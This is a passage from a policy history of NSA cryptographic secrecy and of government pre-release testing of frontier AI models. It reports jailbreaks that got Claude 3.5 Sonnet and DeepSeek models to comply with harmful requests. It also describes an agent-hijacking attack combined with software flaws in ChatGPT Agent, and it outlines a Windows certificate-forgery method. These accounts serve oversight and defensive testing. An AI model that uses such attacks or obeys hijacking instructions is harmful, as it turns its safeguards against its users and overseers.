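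Earlier disclosure would have given victims years to install a fix. It would not have protected everyone, since many victims had not installed a fix that was already 59 days old. The NSA had taken the risk that someone else would find the flaw or steal the tool.

The public does not know whether the interagency board ever considered EternalBlue. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, admitted in 2014 that agencies had not fully followed the 2010 process. The case therefore shows the damage that keeping a flaw secret can do, but offers little evidence of how a working board would have voted.

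On 14 January 2020 Microsoft fixed another serious Windows flaw and, for the first time, publicly credited the NSA with reporting one. It affected digital certificates, which computers use to check that a website or program comes from the organisation it claims to. In certificates that use elliptic curves, the organisation has a secret number d and a public key Q = dG, where G is a standard, public starting point. Only someone who knows d should be able to sign on the organisation's behalf.

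Windows checked that a certificate had the right public key, Q, but not that it used the standard starting point, G. A forger could therefore set a new starting point, G′, equal to Q and use 1 as the secret number. Since 1 × G′ = Q, the public key matched and Windows accepted the forger's signatures. As in the Juniper case, the attacker only had to replace one point with another.

Microsoft said it had seen no attacks using the flaw. The disclosure was good evidence that the new directorate could put defence first, and Neuberger said the NSA wanted credit to build trust. It was weaker evidence of a general change, because the agency had reported flaws to Microsoft before without being named and did not say how long it had known about this one. Forged certificates also threatened the government's own computers, which gave the NSA a strong reason to have the flaw fixed.

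### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers it had designed for small, cheap devices with little computing power. The following year, the American delegation proposed them to ISO, which had earlier adopted Dual EC. The proposal gave foreign governments a chance to show how far they trusted the NSA. In the first consultation, the United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected.

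NSA officials attested that the agency was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let it or anyone else exploit the Simon or Speck ciphers. They had certified the versions with a 128-bit block and a 256-bit key to protect the government's own national security systems. Both ciphers were also very efficient, and neither contained unexplained points like those in Dual EC. Outside researchers had been attacking shortened versions since 2013 without breaking the full ciphers.

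Designers normally explain how they chose each part of a cipher and which attacks they tried. The NSA published no such explanation for Simon and Speck until 2017, after delegates had asked repeatedly, and that explanation relied mostly on other people's analysis. Delegates were especially concerned about the number of rounds. Researchers measure a cipher's safety margin by the share of its rounds that the best attack cannot reach. The NSA said that the two ciphers' margins averaged about 30% and were never below 25%.

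The delegates checked this against the NSA's other figures. The version of Simon with a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key has 68 rounds. The NSA said that the simplest useful patterns faded after about 37 rounds, and estimated "very conservatively" that combining patterns might extend that number by 50%. An attacker can usually extend an attack by one round at each end.

| NSA's estimate of the extension | Rounds an attack might reach | Safety margin |
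|---|---|---|
| 50%, as first published | 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 | 15% |
| 25%, after the objections | 37 × 1.25 + 2 = 48.25 | 29% |

The NSA then halved its estimate, saying readers had mistaken a cautious upper limit for an exact value. Yet its designers had privately told one ISO expert that a pattern probably existed over 18 rounds. That would match a 50% extension for the smallest version of Simon, whose simple patterns last 12 rounds. The delegates calculated even thinner margins for Speck, at most about 18%. A thin margin leaves less room for future attacks to improve before they break a cipher, though it doesn't mean that anyone can break it now.

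Distrust made these gaps more damaging. Reuters reported in 2017 that delegates from several American allies feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said he did not trust the designers. The NSA's attestation could not resolve these fears because delegates could not check what the agency knew. The same problem had arisen with DES, when the NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret. The designers' role as editors of the proposed standard added to the distrust, since it made them responsible for resolving objections to their own work.

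In April 2018, after three and a half years, ISO's cryptography group dropped both Simon and Speck, even though the NSA had already withdrawn the smaller versions. The decision did not bind the rest of ISO, which published standards that November for using the ciphers in the radio tags that shops and warehouses use to track goods. The NSA announced these standards in its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The delegates had technical objections that would have counted against any designer, so suspicion alone does not explain the April vote. But a more trusted designer might have persuaded them more easily that the security margins were sufficient.

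### Crypto AG

In February 2020 Greg Miller of The Washington Post, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The company had sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the owners' names. Miller's main sources were internal histories by the two services.

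The NSA helped design weak versions of Crypto AG's machines. Their output looked random but repeated itself often enough for the agency's code-breakers to recover the messages. Friendly governments could buy secure models. By the 1980s, according to Miller, about 40% of the foreign diplomatic cables and other government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines.

Most of Crypto AG's staff did not know who owned the company, and a few came close to finding out what was wrong with its products. When it hired the electrical engineer Mengia Caflisch in 1978, NSA officials worried that she was too bright not to notice. Her tests correctly identified weaknesses, and she designed a stronger method, but the people who decided what to do with her results worked for the owners she didn't know about. The company made 50 machines with her method before managers intervened, and sold them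 to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

Crypto AG's customers had good reason to be suspicious long before 2020. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the operation. The Baltimore Sun described the NSA's role in 1995. The company denied the allegations and kept many of its customers. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA kept the company until 2018.

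In a November 2020 report, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service later used this knowledge to read foreign messages itself. The committee considered this legal, but criticised the service for keeping it from the government for years. Customers had bought the machines partly because Switzerland was neutral, and like most Swiss ministers, they did not know who owned the company.

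## 2023–2025: safety institutes begin testing models before release

In 2023 government officials depended largely on what the companies building frontier AI models chose to tell them. Crypto AG's customers had been in a similar position, because they could not easily check what its machines did to their messages. In October 2023 the British government was still asking developers to describe their own safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* covers nine areas, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights.

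Britain and the United States each set up a civilian institute so that the government could test models itself. The institutes published some detailed results, but they could test unreleased models only if the companies agreed. Security agencies joined the American work within its first year.

### The institutes and their agreements

According to its *Fourth progress report*, Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had hired more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had run its first published tests that April, on models already available to the public. The American institute (US AISI) grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST explained that testing had to go beyond performance and accuracy, and that the order directed it to write guidelines and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models) for capabilities that could cause harm, for example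 in hacking and biology.

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together. MeriTalk reported that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June. On 29 August, US AISI signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements.

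The companies gave up little control. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). NIST refused to release them because of "commercial sensitivities" (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). The public therefore could not tell whether the agreements allowed a company to delay a test, hold back a version of a model or object to a report.

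### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the first model for which the US and UK institutes published results from parallel pre-release testing, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model's scores are now far out of date, but the institutes' report describes the testing procedure in unusual detail.

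US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had "a limited period of access" to a pre-release version but did not say how many days. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried the tests on practice tasks, looked for and fixed faults that might be limiting the model's performance, and then ran the full set. They compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three.

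| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: 29 hacking tasks for technical people without security training | 90% | 82% |
| UK AISI: 14 hacking tasks at the level of a security apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| US AISI: 40 challenges from public hacking competitions | 32.5% | 35% |
| US AISI: nine tasks in improving an AI model | 57% | 48% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
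| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The hacking tests counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This is sensible because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. It also raises the scores, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would solve the task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

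Most of the differences were small. The upgraded model solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks, and the best comparison model solved four. In the American test, the upgraded model solved 13 of 40 tasks, one fewer than the best comparison model. That gap of 2.5 percentage points means little, because with only 40 tasks the standard error (how much a score might change with a different set of tasks) is about 7 points. The institutes also reported that the gap was smaller than the measurement error.

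In biology, US AISI asked the model 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model did worse than human experts on three of the five question sets, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences, where it could use software tools. UK AISI said only that it was not publishing its own biology findings "at this time", so even this relatively open evaluation was partly private.

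The safeguards did badly. UK AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) that it had written for the previous version. The jailbreak made the new model comply with 77.8% of the harmful requests in one set on a single attempt, and with 97.8% in at least one of five attempts. A different attack, on a version of the model that could use software tools, raised compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%.

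The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. How much the weak safeguards mattered depended on what the model could do without them. The model failed most of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, so a criminal who got past its refusals would have gained only modest help. A model much better at hacking would have been a serious danger with the same safeguards.

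The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a narrow range of abilities, and expected users to find better ways of using the model and of defeating its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so the results might have understated what the model could do. UK AISI admitted that it had corrected some severe errors after running its full hacking test, and that it might have recorded some technical faults in other tests as failures by the model.

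These admissions make the report more credible. Its use of public tasks, including all 40 American hacking challenges, also adds credibility because other researchers could run them on the released model.

Anthropic saw the initial findings before it released the model. It mentioned the joint test in its documentation on 22 October, the day of the release, but the institutes did not publish their results until 19 November. The institutes did not list a review by Anthropic among the steps they took. But because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had a right to ask for changes to the report. They also could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model in response to the findings, because the institutes had tested a pre-release version.

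The institutes ran similar tests on OpenAI's o1 that December. This time they tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development but not its safeguards, and they again gave the developer their initial findings before release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### The NSA's place in the testing

In October 2024 a White House memorandum on AI and national security divided the government's testing between civilian and security agencies. President Biden put US AISI in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing and made it the main contact for developers. He gave the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how much models could help with offensive hacking. The Department of Energy was to lead testing for nuclear risks. Agencies that tested models had to send US AISI their results within 30 days, as far as the rules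 on classified information allowed.

The Computer Security Act of 1987 had divided responsibilities in much the same way, but a later president could replace Biden's memorandum without Congress's approval. The exception for classified information also left a large gap. It applied most obviously to the NSA's tests, which the civilian institute could not do itself.

Biden also let agencies test unreleased models to decide whether to buy them, and left judgements about national security uses to the agencies concerned. In the same memorandum, he ordered a working group to find ways to speed up AI purchases for defence and intelligence. An agency such as the NSA could therefore examine a new model as both a possible threat and a possible purchase.

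The memorandum required officials planning classified chemical and biological evaluations to consider how to keep the tests from being "misconstrued" as "offensive capability development". The instructions for the NSA's hacking tests included no such requirement, although the NSA did develop offensive hacking capabilities.

On 20 November, the day after the Claude report came out, US AISI announced a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the NSA, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. US AISI chaired the group. The members were to jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises.

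Anthropic also worked directly with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, on a filter to detect attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic said it had put the filter into use and would share the approach with other developers.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, also had security links. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism, suggested some of the harmful requests the institute compiled for its safeguard tests. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

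The NSA was part of the American testing system more than a year before it began deciding which models needed review. The institutes had good reason to seek help from people who knew how real attackers worked, and none of this is evidence that an intelligence agency altered a test result.

### New names and a new mandate

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority.

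The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and continued to lead unclassified testing, but was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick's list left out privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, which Biden's memorandum had said testing should also address where appropriate.

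Lutnick also told CAISI to work with the intelligence agencies on evaluations, to look for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These duties could conflict, because a frank report on an American model's faults might help a foreign regulator justify new rules.

CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek under its new mandate and published the results on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) based on that DeepSeek model were on average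 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work.

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone could download the models. In this respect the evaluation was more independent than the one of Claude. Other researchers could repeat the public benchmarks, though not the private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

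The government's interest in the result was also more obvious. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2024 the institutes had cautioned that they were not endorsing any of the models they compared. Less than a year before the DeepSeek evaluation, they had found that jailbreaks got a leading American model to comply with most harmful requests. The tests differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the earlier result suggests that DeepSeek was weak partly because it was behind its American competitors. That December, NIST (2025) published another CAISI evaluation, which again measured how far models agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

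### Flaws found and repaired

CAISI's work with American developers increasingly resembled a security service. In July 2025 it looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two software vulnerabilities that it at first thought attackers could not use. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

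The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI's testers reduced-safeguard models and unreleased versions of its defences, let them read the reasoning of the models that monitored users, and turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and tested again after OpenAI made repairs.

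Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, which gave both agencies access to models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. After one successful attack, the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

These repairs are the best evidence that voluntary access made AI products safer. Testers would probably have found fewer flaws if they had been forced to treat the companies as opponents. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies with providing the "in-depth model access" that the work required.

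The public learned about the test results mainly from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short statement that refers readers to the two developers' blog posts for details. The companies had good reason to describe the flaws they had fixed, but readers could not tell whether other flaws remained unfixed. The 2024 Claude report contained less about repairs, but the testers wrote it themselves.

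### Test subjects and suppliers

On 14 July 2025, in the same month that CAISI was testing ChatGPT Agent, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a range of military work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, and *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported that they would run for two years. The office was also a founding member of the TRAINS task force, so it was helping to test the industry's models while buying from it.

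Companies were also creating products specifically for government. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had launched a government line of its Grok models. The company had also joined a federal purchasing list that would let every federal department, agency and office buy its products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI now supplied the Pentagon while CAISI tested their models. Google and xAI were in the same position from May 2026, when CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported.

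The government was prepared to spend far more on using these models than on checking them. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over two years, each company would receive $100 million a year. Transformer put CAISI's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. CAISI also had trouble competing for staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that new PhD graduates often earn twice as much at an AI company as the government is allowed to pay most of its employees.

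CAISI did not buy models or use them for spying, so it was a more disinterested tester than the NSA could be. But it belonged to a department that promoted American AI and a government that was becoming a major AI customer. In 2024 the two institutes had shown that a government tester could publish unflattering results about a developer that had given it access. This gave them no right to see the next model. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

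Companies were also free to ignore what the testers found. Transformer pointed out that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government had a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Publication depended on the developers' goodwill and on the administration, which in June 2026 stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessment reports.

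## February–June 2026: the NSA becomes the judge of frontier models

Anthropic, one of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, fell out with the Pentagon within eight months. The Pentagon declared the company a national security risk, while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's most advanced model. In June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models were good enough at hacking to need government review.

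### The supply-chain designation

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company's terms let the agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision.

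In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

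Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

Michael had also written the four-page risk assessment behind the designation, although Pentagon regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors". He later explained that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganisation. Even so, the same official was negotiating with Anthropic and assessing the danger it posed.

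### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth relied on two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
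| Court | federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the California case, the government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its suppliers test each version before using it. The government's argument changed as this became clear. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates, and government lawyers eventually argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" one. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic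 for criticising it.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reached the opposite result. He began with the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which it trains to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of principles and values. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed.

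The majority did not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. They looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company's ordinary power to shape its own model can be a security risk. CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

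Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the government could simply not buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

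The incidents in the record are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited to Lin occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

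The government's better argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that commanders need to know that a model will do what they ask, and the values a company has trained into it are hard to inspect. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the government in court, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objected that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

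That argument could apply to other developers, since they also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Katsas's opinion doesn't forbid safeguards, and officials must still find that excluding a product is necessary for national security. But a company that wants military customers now has a reason to consider whether it might lose them over a safeguard.

The conflict arose partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington saw a dispute over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive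 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### Mythos changes officials' minds

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. About 40 organisations had access at first, but Anthropic named only 12. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, the project found more than 10,000 serious flaws, some of which people had overlooked for decades. Mozilla fixed about 270 in Firefox with the help of Mythos and other models. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) noted that Mozilla gave much of the credit to the software it had built around the models.

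Anthropic had briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was negotiating over access for federal agencies. Civilian departments such as Energy and the Treasury had reason to want Mythos because they are responsible for protecting the electric grid and the financial system, and it could show them where an attacker might get in. A preliminary order from Lin in March had left them free to deal with the company.

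One administration official told Axios that every agency "except War" wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another said the government had a duty to evaluate every model, but accused the company of using "fear tactics" and a "cyber weapon" to find friends in government. Anthropic did benefit from officials' alarm about Mythos, but this is not evidence that it exaggerated the model's abilities. On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary, and both sides called the meeting productive.

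Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said use was spreading within the Pentagon, but could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) could not immediately verify the story. Later reporting on the agency's experiments with American and foreign networks supported Axios' account.

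The Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. That might explain why staff kept using older versions of Claude, but not why the NSA took on a new model. Defense One wrote that the agency had obtained "carveouts", or exceptions. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence against its case, noting that its lawyers had not explained why it would work with a company it supposedly considered an intolerable risk. The Pentagon nonetheless upheld the designation in the first week of June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

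### The engineers inside the NSA

That same week the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos and help staff use it for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributed the details to two people familiar with the arrangement, who told the newspaper the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up.

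Other outlets spread the report without adding evidence. The Next Web credited it to a different publication, TechTimes, which could make a reader think that two newsrooms had found the same thing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* went further than Paganini by describing offensive use as already under way. The placement of the engineers is therefore plausible but rests on one newspaper's unnamed sources, and the claim that the NSA had used Mythos in real break-ins has less support.

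The work described in the report would not have broken Anthropic's own rules. Its terms for military customers already allowed offensive hacking, and neither of its two remaining limits covers breaking into a foreign government's network. But its staff would have been tailoring a model for an agency that would soon judge the company's next models. The engineers could have learned which abilities the NSA valued most, and the agency could have learned more about Mythos than any outside evaluator.

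### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

Officials were also fighting over who should test such models for the government. The Commerce Department's CAISI already had two years of experience testing models before release. In April the department hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed sources in a *Washington Post* report reproduced in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

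MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* says the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. There is a reasonable case for not letting someone test a recent employer's products. But Anthropic was also suing the government, and the White House had shown that it could remove the country's chief civilian tester within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within about three months.

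On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* quotes Fall as calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding the technology. Within days the announcement disappeared from NIST's website for a time. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that staff were told to take the page down but not why. Uren cited *The Washington Post*, whose sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House. Neither account suggests that the agreements had ended.

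The national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, had proposed a rival centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Someone involved told *The Washington Post* that the dispute over the proposal was a "knife fight". Supporters argued that a model that could break into computers by itself was a matter for intelligence agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies ran the tests, and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon.

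Uren thought the intelligence agencies should help with testing but not be in charge of it, because the NSA is not expert in areas such as AI's biological and chemical dangers. Commerce's warning about cooperation was harder to assess. Companies had good reason to prefer a tester that did not also break into networks, but Anthropic had given the NSA access to Mythos within weeks of being blacklisted.

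Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying it might weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. It would also have given the government 90 days to review a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, helped persuade Trump to wait, and that he dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days. Trump signed the version with the 30-day period on 2 June.

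### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The main provisions are in section 3, published in the Federal Register. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for reviewing the strongest models. He told them to consult several other officials.

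| | Setting up the test and the scheme | Designating covered frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | jointly responsible | decides |
| CISA | jointly responsible | consulted |
| Treasury | jointly responsible | not named |
| National cyber director | consulted | consulted |
| President's science adviser | consulted | consulted |
| NIST, which includes CAISI | consulted | not named |

CAISI does not appear in the order. Trump put the NSA in charge of judging frontier models' hacking abilities and reduced NIST to an adviser, reversing the roles Congress had set for civilian standards in 1987. The NSA's formal partners were in a poor position to challenge it. The Brennan Center noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead.

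Section 3(a) requires the agencies to build and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director then makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model has reached it, or both. Defense One took it to include judging individual models. A director with both powers could change the threshold and decide which models had reached it, and outsiders would see neither step.

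The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The NSA's director might decide alone, or the three agencies might have to agree. A company could therefore hand over a model and never learn how the government had scored it. The order does not require the agencies to publish anything, even a summary, and includes no procedure for a company or researcher to dispute a result.

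The test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, or that tended to deceive its users, would fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protection from threats such as cyberattacks. CAISI could still test for other dangers under its own agreements, but designation as a covered frontier model would not indicate whether a model posed them.

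Under the voluntary scheme in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The access period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be earlier than the public release cited in some news reports.

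Government access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks of an unreleased model, which could be dangerous. The requirements on "use" could limit an agency to testing the model, or could allow it to use the model against foreign networks before anyone else had it. Trump left this to be settled later, so the order neither permits nor rules out such operations.

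Developers and the government would also choose the trusted partners together, to protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking. In April, Anthropic itself had controlled access to Mythos. Under the scheme, officials could argue for a rural hospital or small bank that a company might overlook, but they could also favour companies they liked. The order includes no rule for settling disagreements over who gets access.

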